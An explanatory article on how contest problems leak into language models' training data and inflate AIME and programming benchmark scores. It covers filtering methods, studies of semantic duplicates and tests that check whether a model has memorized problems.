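# Contamination and memorization in AI scores on mathematics and programming contests

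## How contest problems reach training data and what a score then measures

AI developers commonly report their language models' scores on problems from mathematics and programming contests. The problems are hard, and a computer can easily check most of the answers. Soon after a contest, anyone can read the problems and their solutions on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. A model may therefore be tested on problems that were already in its training data, along with their solutions.

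*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their answers, or close variants of them in a model's training data. It can lead to *memorization*, where the model gives an answer because the answer was in the data, without working it out. Contamination doesn't prove memorization, since a model may still solve a problem from its training data by reasoning, or fail to solve it. A reader of a contest score needs to know its *inflation*, which is the number of points by which the score exceeds what the same model would get on equally hard problems that were not in its training data.

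### The contests

Reports on AI models refer most often to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for American high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America runs it for the top scorers on two easier contests, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each AIME paper has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II. A model's score on "AIME 2025" usually covers both, so each of the 30 problems is worth about 3.3 points out of 100. The format protects well against lucky guesses, since a blind guess is right one time in a thousand, but it protects badly against leaks because a year's answer key is only 30 short numbers.

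The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) also has problems with a single final answer, though the answer may be a fraction or contain a root. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly held contests, uses 30 problems from HMMT's February round. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are proof contests with six problems each. Contestants write out full arguments, and people have to grade them; for *MathArena*, two judges read every solution that a model wrote. Remembering a final answer earns little in a proof contest, because a model would have to reproduce the argument.

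The websites Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode hold programming contests throughout the year. They run each submitted program on test cases that the contestant can't see. LiveCodeBench, a common test for AI models, draws its problems from these three sites. AIME and LiveCodeBench are *short-answer tests*, which are sets of self-contained problems for which a machine checks the final number or program.

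### Training stages and the training cutoff

Developers train a model in stages, and contest problems can enter at any of them. Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI released all the data for its Olmo 3 models, so they give the clearest view of the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text from the web. It then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. In *fine-tuning*, which comes next, the model learns to imitate good responses to questions, and then to prefer better responses over worse ones.

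The last stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. The model writes several attempts at each problem. For mathematics, a program compares each attempt's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs test cases. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This stage needs only problems with answers or test cases, which contests produce, and doesn't require worked solutions. Ettinger and colleagues used about 30,000 mathematics problems and 23,000 programming problems at this stage for their reasoning model, mostly from collections that other groups had assembled.

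A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. It comes before the release date, often by months, and it determines which contests could be in the data. The specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* list a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. The 2026 USAMO took place on 21 and 22 March. If the stated cutoff is right, that contest is a clean test for Claude Fable 5, even though it was eleven weeks old when the model came out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the successor, so the contest is not a clean test for that model.

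A model's stated training cutoff does not guarantee that it has seen no later problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on models that predict future events, warns that developers do not intend published cutoff dates as a guarantee for testers. A stated date may cover only pretraining, while later stages use newer data. This matters for contests because whole collections of problems are added during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the model's release date is a strict upper bound on the date of its training data, so Balunovic and colleagues put a warning on their leaderboard beside every model released after the contest. This rule is safe, but it can flag valid scores. For example, it would flag Claude Fable 5 on the 2026 USAMO.

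Measured cutoffs can also fall earlier than stated ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built on dated facts, puts the end of reliable knowledge for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, against a declared cutoff of July 2024. *Dated Data* (2024) found similar mismatches for particular sources and traced them to leftover duplicates and to web crawls whose contents don't match the date of the crawl. An early measured cutoff doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that knows little about the news from the last few months of its training data may still have been trained on a contest paper from those months.

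### From contest day to the training set

Contest problems usually appear online first in a forum. Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) is a website where students discuss contest mathematics, and its wiki collects past papers. Its page *2026 AIME I* had links in place for the problems, answer key and solutions while the test was still listed as upcoming in February 2026.

Copies then spread to sites where programmers share data and code. Anyone can download the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from Hugging Face, a site for datasets and models, with what *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes as official answers and step-by-step solutions. Researchers who test models also add copies. Balunovic and colleagues publish their problems and the models' responses, with the code on GitHub, so a contest that served as a clean test could become training material soon afterward.

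Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, document one way that forum problems reach training sets. They started with 620,000 discussions from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forums and used a language model to extract 580,000 problems from the opening posts. Dropping multiple-choice, yes-or-no and defective problems left 550,000. They then used a language model to find problems that closely resembled those in popular tests, and removing these left 540,000. Nearly half of the final set, 260,000 problems, began as proof problems, which a model had rewritten as questions with a final answer.

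Two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then wrote up to 32 solutions for each problem. Moshkov and colleagues kept 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. Where the forum gave no answer, they treated the most common answer among the attempts as correct. This left an average of about six long solutions per problem, in wording that never appeared on the forum. So if a test problem slips through the removal step, it enters the training data several times, each time with a newly written solution. Moshkov and colleagues checked their progress on 256 AIME and HMMT problems from the same forums, using only problems from 2024 and 2025 to reduce the risk of overlap.

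Other collections take problems directly from old contest papers. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 problems with answers, including AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, according to *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026). DAPO-Math-17k takes problems from online sources and, according to *Prune as You Generate* (2026), changes them so that every answer is an integer, which is easier to check. A search for a problem's original wording can miss the changed version.

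### Grades of exposure

A training text can stand closer to or further from a test problem. Take a question in the style of an easy AIME problem: how many positive integers below 1000 are multiples of 7 but not of 5? (The answer is 114.)

- An *exact duplicate* is a training text that contains this question word for word, up to formatting.
- A *rephrasing* keeps the numbers and changes the story. A printer numbers tickets from 1 to 999, and someone counts those whose number divides by 7 and not by 5. The answer is still 114.
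- A *semantic duplicate* is any differently worded text such that learning to solve it suffices to solve the test problem. Rephrasings belong here, but so does the general task of counting the numbers below *n* that are multiples of *a* and not of *b*, although 114 appears nowhere in it.
- *Practice on the same kind of problem* means other counting problems, in which the same trick of subtracting an overlap may help but the student still has to find out where.

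The definition of a semantic duplicate comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's real examples involves MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job with different names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked.

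Developers routinely delete exact duplicates, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, and text that other models generated from the originals.

Nobody seriously disputes that exact copies and rephrasings are contamination, but people disagree about looser matches. Spiesberger and colleagues count a more general problem as a duplicate if the same algorithm solves it, and they note that other definitions leave such problems out. Much of the earlier literature treats the effect of duplicates on a model as a form of memorization. Spiesberger and colleagues call it generalization, because models also improved on problems of the same test that had no duplicate in the training data, which the models cannot have memorized. If related tests show no gain, they call it *shallow generalization*.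 Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when a developer uses scores on a test to choose between versions of a model, even if no problem from the test entered the training data.

Practice on the same kind of problem is the most contested case. Many researchers treat it as ordinary training. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for instance, trains on DeepScaleR, tests on AIME 2024 to 2026, and describes the two as disjoint. They share no problems, but the problems are of the same type. A student who prepares for AIME by working through forty years of old papers isn't cheating either. The disagreement is about what the score is meant to measure. After such practice, it is still a valid measure of skill at AIME problems, but it may overstate mathematical reasoning in general, because few other kinds of mathematics come with thousands of graded exercises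 in the same format.

Some evidence suggests that practice builds a skill that carries over to new contests. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems from DAPO-Math-17K and a similar collection, using a method that also exposes the model to misleading hints. Its score rose from 61.5% to 74.3% on AIME 2024 and from 56.8% to 70.8% on AIME 2026, which took place after the original model's cutoff. If the extra training had mainly taught the model old answers, its score would probably have risen more on the older contest, but it rose slightly less. Its score on Minerva Math, whose questions come mainly from university courses, also rose by 7.4 points. The AIME comparison rests on 30 problems a year, and it holds only if both practice collections predate February 2026, as DAPO-Math-17K (from 2025) does. Still, the results suggest that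 training on old contest problems produces more than recall. Under the definition used here, this kind of practice is not contamination.

### How many points a leak adds

Suppose that a share *f* of the problems in a test has leaked into the training data. The model solves a share *m* of the leaked problems and a share *a* of the unseen ones, and the two groups are equally hard. Its reported score is then

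score = *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

Without the leak the score would be *a*. Subtracting gives the inflation:

inflation = *f* × (*m* − *a*)

With *f* = 0.3, *m* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.6, the inflation is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. That is about three of the thirty AIME problems set each year. If the model would solve 95% of the problems anyway (*a* = 0.95), the same leak adds nothing, and the score is accurate despite the contamination.

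A given leak therefore inflates a weak model's score more than a strong model's. A model with *a* = 0.2 gains 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 points, which raises its reported score to 42.5%. The model with *a* = 0.6 has a reported score of 70.5%, so the leak shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 28. In general, the leak multiplies the gap by 1 − *f* if both models do equally well on the leaked problems. But a weaker model may retain less of its training text, in which case it gains less than the formula suggests.

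The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems are more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. The formula depends on how the model would have done on the leaked problems without the leak. If the leaked 30% are mostly easy and the model would have solved 85% of them without help, the inflation is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.85), or 3 points, even if its ability over the whole test is still 60%.

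For old mathematics contests, *f* may be close to 1 because people post all of the problems online. The reported score is then roughly *m* and depends very little on *a*. A model that scores 95% on AIME 2024 might have an *a* of 0.95 or of 0.5, and there is no way to tell which from that score alone. Estimating *a* requires other data, most directly the model's score on a contest of similar difficulty held after its training cutoff.

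The formula does not account for shallow generalization. If training on near-copies of some problems also improves the model on the remaining problems of the same test, *a* itself rises. The score then correctly describes how the model does on unseen problems of that test, but it may still mislead anyone who takes it as a sign of wider ability.

### The time horizon and the lead of short-answer tests

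Points on different tests, such as AIME and a test of software repair, are hard to compare because they have no common unit. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, uses human working time as the unit. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

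METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still only shows that a model can do one-hour tasks.

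An *agentic test* is one in which the model works through many steps with tools, for example to repair a software project or operate a computer through its screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons on computer-use tests were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on contest mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons on METR's own software tasks, which are also agentic, were in the same range as those on the contests. The gap between short-answer and agentic tests therefore depends heavily on which agentic test is used.

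Leaked problems might explain why models look further along on short-answer tests than on agentic ones, since contest papers circulate quickly with their answers attached. But short-answer scores would have to be inflated more than agentic scores, and by enough to lengthen a time horizon many times over. Reinforcement learning could also explain the lead without any leak. METR points out that test tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and this is especially true of a problem whose answer is a number below 1000. A contest held after the training cutoff would help distinguish the two explanations, because the lead should shrink there if it comes from leaked problems and persist if it comes from practice.

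## Searching the training data for copies and near-copies

The most direct way to check a contest score for contamination is to search the model's training data for the contest's problems. A search can show what share of the problems leaked (the *f* in the inflation formula) and in what form, but not how many extra problems the model solved because of the leak. To measure that, researchers train models with and without the leaked texts and compare the scores. These studies use small models.

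### Filters that match wording

The simplest method is *exact substring match*, in which a program searches each training text for the test problem as an unbroken run of characters. A long match is almost always a real copy, but a single different character prevents a match. The method is prone to missing copies of contest mathematics problems because people type the same formula in different ways, some as plain text and others with formatting commands.

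*N-gram overlap* can detect copies with some changes. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The filter lists every n-gram in the test problem, counts how many also occur in the training text, and removes the text if the share is above a threshold. If each word or number counts as one token, the earlier question about positive integers below 1000 has 14 tokens and therefore ten runs of five.

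| Training text | Runs of five shared with the test problem |
|---|---|
| Problem 3. How many positive integers below 1000 are multiples of 7 but not of 5? Answer: 114. | 10 of 10 |
| How many positive integers under 1000 are multiples of 7 but not of 5? | 5 of 10 |
| A printer numbers tickets from 1 to 999. How many tickets have a number that divides by 7 but not by 5? | 0 of 10 |

With a threshold of 40%, the filter removes the first two texts and keeps the third, which has the same answer. Matching shorter runs would help a little, since the ticket version shares the three tokens "7 but not" with the original. But so do many harmless texts, and a filter triggered by three shared tokens would discard much good training data.

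Searching for long runs of matching tokens produces few false matches, but small edits can hide a copy. A 60-token problem contains 41 overlapping runs of 20 tokens. If someone changes only the 20th and 40th tokens, 40 of those runs no longer match, and the overlap falls from 100% to about 2%.

A *canary string* is a unique string of random characters that a test's author puts in its files. Developers then drop every document that contains the string from the training data. This removes even rephrased problems and worked solutions, as long as whoever posts them copies the string too. Contest organizers write their papers for students, so they have no reason to include one, and a student who retypes a problem on a forum wouldn't copy it anyway.

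### One developer's filters in practice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three such filters in unusual detail. The first removed documents with five or more exact matches of a test's question-and-answer pairs. The second removed documents with more than 40% overlap, measured in runs of 20 tokens, with any test. The third removed documents containing either of two widely used canary strings, sometimes along with associated documents.

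The thresholds suit some tests better than others. Anthropic describes the five-match rule as effective for multiple-choice tests, where a leak is often a file with many questions. A forum page with one AIME problem and its answer has only one match, so the rule doesn't remove it. The card doesn't specify whether the 40% in the other rule is a share of the document's runs or the test's. The distinction matters for a long forum thread that quotes one AIME problem word for word, because the thread contains all of the problem's runs, but they make up only a small part of it.

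After filtering, Anthropic staff searched the remaining data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the tests. They found low contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Contamination was worse for the AIME, with rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the data despite targeted efforts to remove them. Anthropic attributed such failures to differences in formatting. Staff had noticed the problem when the model gave correct AIME answers that didn't follow from its own working.

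The card doesn't report how many documents got past the filters or estimate their effect on the AIME score. It does show that a developer can carefully run all the usual filters and still train on AIME solutions.

### Searching by meaning

To find the ticket version of the example, a search has to compare what texts mean. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The ticket problem and the integer problem should have similar embeddings, but so should many other problems about multiples that have different solutions.

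Researchers therefore add a second step, in which a language model judges whether someone who can solve the training problem can also solve the test problem. The model judges only the pairs that the embeddings pick out as likely matches, because judging every possible pair would take far too much computation.

Yang and colleagues drew attention to this kind of leak in 2023. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, that work showed that common training sets contain semantic duplicates, that standard filters miss them, and that they raise a model's score on the duplicated items. Yang and colleagues worked with general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. They didn't test whether scores also rise on other items of the same test, which became the main question of the 2026 study.

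Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data for the open model Olmo 3 and all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they picked candidates from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to it, up to 100 from each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of problem and candidate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

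Of the 468 Codeforces problems, 75.9% had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest texts, as did every problem in MBPP, the set of simple Python exercises. The Codeforces result depends heavily on the depth of the search, since the single closest text was a duplicate for only 28% of problems. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were.

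#### How far to trust the 76%

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a hundredth of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates. They checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

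That last number applies to single pairs, but a Codeforces problem counts as contaminated if any of its candidates passes. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates and its errors were independent, 63% of problems with 100 candidates each would have at least one false hit (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated problems in the hand-labelled Codeforces pairs, but 23 is too few to rule out a 1% error rate. The check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many false hits, but the published error rates describe only the first judge, which makes the claim to a lower bound less secure.

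The definition of a duplicate matters at least as much. The search confirmed 1,150 Codeforces pairs, or two to three per problem on average. In 63% of them, the two texts pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. In another 8%, the training data contains a more general problem. Only 27%, about 310 pairs, restate the test problem, whether nearly word for word, in other words, or in another language. If only restatements count as duplicates, at most 66% of the test problems have one, and fewer if some problems have several.

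The looser matches still matter. Finding the right algorithm is often most of the work in solving a programming contest problem, so a model that has learned it from another problem has a real advantage.

#### What the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters over the duplicates they had found. A rule that OpenAI described for GPT-4, based on shared strings of 50 characters, did best, removing 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs. Their reproduction of Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. Together, all the methods removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

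Low rates are expected because most of the pairs consist of two different problems, which no filter on wording could catch. Olmo's developers had also already filtered their data, which may have removed some of the cases that were easier to catch. But restatements make up 27% of the pairs, and all the filters together removed less than 11%, so they must have missed most of the restated problems too.

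Other developers' filters are unlikely to do much better. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model reports and found that every filtering method named in them matches wording, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions filtering by meaning but doesn't name the method. As a possible replacement for matching wording, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the judge's labels, one for each programming test. On pairs held back from training, the classifiers found 84% of the Codeforces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates, with few false alarms. These results were also measured against the judge's labels, so they carry over its mistakes.

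Even exact copies sometimes end up in training data. The search found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model's developers have since corrected the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the copies the likely cause, but determining how much of the 4.5-point gain came from ordinary training would require a run without them.

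### What near-copies do to a score

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split a test in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves. If the model only memorizes, its score should rise only on the half whose duplicates it saw. They also gave it a related test as a control, because a broader gain in ability should raise that score too.

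They did this for ZebraLogic, MBPP and MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer. Some runs used exact copies and others used new semantic duplicates, such as a mystery retold with the same clues. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out its reasoning for the training answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate.

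| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Control test: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 / 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 / 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

Results differed across the three tests. On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on retold stories. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy. Exact copies of ZebraLogic helped, but about half the test was already in Olmo 3's training data, so the model had already seen some of the supposedly unseen half. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly on the seen half, as expected from memorization, while semantic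 duplicates gave a smaller gain on both halves. The standard error of each MBPP score is about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half could be partly chance.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplicates cause shallow generalization, a gain that spreads within a test but not to related tests. The MuSR results fit this conclusion best, but the control is weak. It is a harder set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scores 28% and random guessing gets about 24%, so a modest gain in ability might not show up there. The control for ZebraLogic uses science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. For MBPP, the control score rose by almost 12 points, so that gain wasn't shallow.

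A simpler reading of the MuSR result is that the whole gain came from practice on the same kind of problem. For problems in the unseen half, the training texts contained no duplicates, only other murder mysteries of the same type with good worked answers. That half improved as much as the seen half, so having a duplicate of a particular problem added nothing measurable. Training on the texts most similar to MuSR in Olmo's data left accuracy between 65% and 69%, but this doesn't count against the simpler reading. The search had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in that data, so those runs included neither duplicates nor practice on murder mysteries. Training on newly written mysteries that match no test problem would separate the two explanations.

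#### Gains at realistic rates

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested contamination at a rate meant to match real training data. For a typical MBPP problem, 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 training examples. To apply this rate to MuSR, they wrote four duplicates for each of 125 problems and mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes, the contaminated Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than a model trained only on clean data. Two Qwen models of similar size gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

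Olmo's gain on the unseen half is less certain than the Qwen models' gains. After five passes, the contaminated and clean versions of Olmo did equally well on that half, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated Qwen models were already ahead of the clean ones after five passes.

Calling the number of duplicates "realistic" is also generous. It is realistic for a single MBPP problem, but MBPP consists of beginners' exercises that occur all over the web. Codeforces problems had only a few duplicates each in everything the study searched. The study also added the duplicates for all 125 problems at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set.

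The study measured none of these gains on Codeforces or the AIME. It found near-copies of Codeforces problems but didn't train models on them to measure the effect, and it didn't look for AIME problems. Its models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The gains of 10 or 20 points therefore can't simply be subtracted from a frontier model's contest score.

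### How many copies it takes

One copy of a test question in trillions of training tokens may have no lasting effect. Several groups have trained models from scratch on data containing a known number of copies of test questions, to find out how the effect depends on that number.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice tests into the pretraining data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and left other questions out for comparison. When trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends, the largest model correctly answered 52.1% of the questions left out of its training data. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that appeared there four times, 82.3% of those that appeared twelve times, and 95.4% of those that appeared 144 times.

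With these figures, *m* − *a* in the inflation formula is 15.5 points for four copies, so if 30% of a test had leaked in this way, the inflation would be 0.3 × 15.5, or about 4.7 points.

Larger models gained more from the same leak. With the amount of training text held fixed, four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

Further training on new text reduces the score gain from contamination. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into a short early stretch of the smallest model's training, then continued on fresh data. After training on five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh data, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times than on questions that had never appeared. They also took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and trained it on four tests four times each, which raised its scores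 by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies now added about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19. Most recent models are trained on even more tokens relative to their size, so a few copies early in pretraining probably add little to their scores.

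These tests were all multiple choice, so the model only had to pick the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that is closer to a contest because the model has to write out a solution. They trained separate models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test. With up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

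That jump came entirely from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved practically none of them. Even on the original problems, recitation was easily disrupted, because a model normally picks each token with some randomness and one wrong token can derail a memorized solution. At a common level of randomness, the heavily contaminated models' scores fell by a factor of up to 40. Randomness disrupted short solutions less than long ones, which suggests that a bare three-digit AIME answer would be easier to retain than a full solution.

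Even a single copy in the training data made the text of the solutions far more probable to the model. The increase was larger than the fitted trend predicts for any amount of training on clean data, though that prediction extrapolates a long way from very small models. The share of problems that the models solved barely changed at one copy. Finding one copy of a problem therefore shows that the training data is contaminated, but not that the score is inflated.

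This study seems to contradict the one on semantic duplicates, where rewording made little difference to the gain on MuSR. Differences between the models probably explain most of the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues used models of at most 344 million parameters that couldn't do competition mathematics, so they could only reproduce what they had memorized. Olmo 3 is twenty times larger and could already solve two thirds of the MuSR mysteries. Its training also ended with worked reasoning, so no later data diluted the effect.

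The reassuring results on forgetting come from pretraining, but collections of contest problems typically enter during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when little training remains. Developers may also go through them several times, and each problem can come with several solutions, about six in the forum-based set that Moshkov and colleagues built. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same texts instead of new ones, forgetting stopped before the effect was gone. None of these studies inserted test problems into reinforcement learning, so they do not measure the effect of a leak at that stage.

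### Who can run the search

A university group could handle the computation for these searches, since Spiesberger and colleagues computed their embeddings in about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. But the searches also require the training data, which most frontier developers don't publish. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was trained on what Anthropic calls a proprietary mix, including public web pages up to May 2025, data bought or licensed from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who agreed to this, and text generated inside the company. An outsider can search the public web for AIME solutions but has no access to the rest.

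An outsider could rely on the developer's account of its filters. If the account covers only filters that match wording, it gives some assurance about exact copies but very little about rephrased ones. It is more useful if it also states which tests the filters covered, whether they ran on the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and what a search by hand still found. A developer that admits some AIME solutions remained in its data therefore gives readers more information than one that says only that it "decontaminated" its data. Olmo 3's contamination came to light only because its developers published everything, so Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating the model as unusually contaminated.

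Open training data can also stand in for data that companies keep closed. If a problem has many near-copies in Olmo's data, it probably has them in closed data too, because much of both comes from the web. Closed data may well contain more near-copies, since developers now use models to rewrite training texts on a large scale. Readers can use the open data to identify which problems to distrust, but not to measure how much another model's score is inflated. To measure that, an outsider has to test the model itself, which only requires sending it problems and reading its answers.

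## Testing whether a model remembers a problem

A model that memorized a problem's wording in training can often complete the text when given only the beginning. A model can't work out the missing words through mathematical skill, so a correct completion is evidence that it has seen the text.

### Cutting the problem short

In the *partial-prompt test*, the tester cuts a problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, gives the model the first part and lets it continue. A program then compares the continuation with the missing text and checks whether it contains the right answer.

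When the earlier question about positive integers below 1000 is cut at 60%, the prompt is "How many positive integers below 1000 are multiples" and the missing words are "of 7 but not of 5". A model that writes exactly these words scores an *exact match*. A model that writes "of 3 but not of 5" has five of the six words in the right order, so it scores 83% on ROUGE-L, a looser measure based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the continuation also gives the answer, 114, the model passes the answer check even though the prompt didn't contain the numbers 7 and 5.

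Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and, for comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can download Qwen2.5, but its training data has not been published. One of the test problems comes from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH collection. It asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B continued with a different question, about numbers of divisors.

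The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the models reconstructed exactly when given the first 80%, 60% or 40% of the text. LiveMathBench is a set of mathematics problems, and the version used here is from May 2025.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (80 / 60 / 40) | Llama 3.1-8B (80 / 60 / 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
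| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models. On both, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better than Llama at completing problems from the two shorter cuts. If it had been good at guessing how contest problems usually continue, it should have guessed some of the newer ones too.

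The 80% cut is less reliable. Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems at that length, although it was released before the contest took place. Many AIME problems end in a stock phrase asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, which probably explains most of these completions. A completion rate therefore needs a baseline from another model or from newer problems.

Testing whether a model can answer a problem from only part of its text also requires a baseline, because a model can sometimes solve a problem without its ending or reach the right number by luck. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 72.2% given the full text. The chat version of Llama 3.1-8B answered 15.0% correctly from the first 60%.

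#### What a completion proves

Results on AIME 2024 come closest to showing that a contest score included memorized answers. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on the full problems and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of each one. On AIME 2025, it scored 6.9% on the full problems and 0% on the shortened ones.

The inflation could still be smaller than 14 points, because the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. It could also be larger, because the model might remember other answers only when it reads the full problem. A positive result shows that the model saw certain problems in training, which sets a minimum for the leaked share *f* in the inflation formula, but it doesn't show how the model would have done without the leak (*a*).

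#### Finished models reveal less

Most of these results come from *base models*, which have been pretrained but have not gone through the later stages of training. Base models tend to continue whatever text they receive. A finished chat model is more likely to answer the fragment or ask for the rest, and then the test shows little sign of memorization even if the problem was in the training data.

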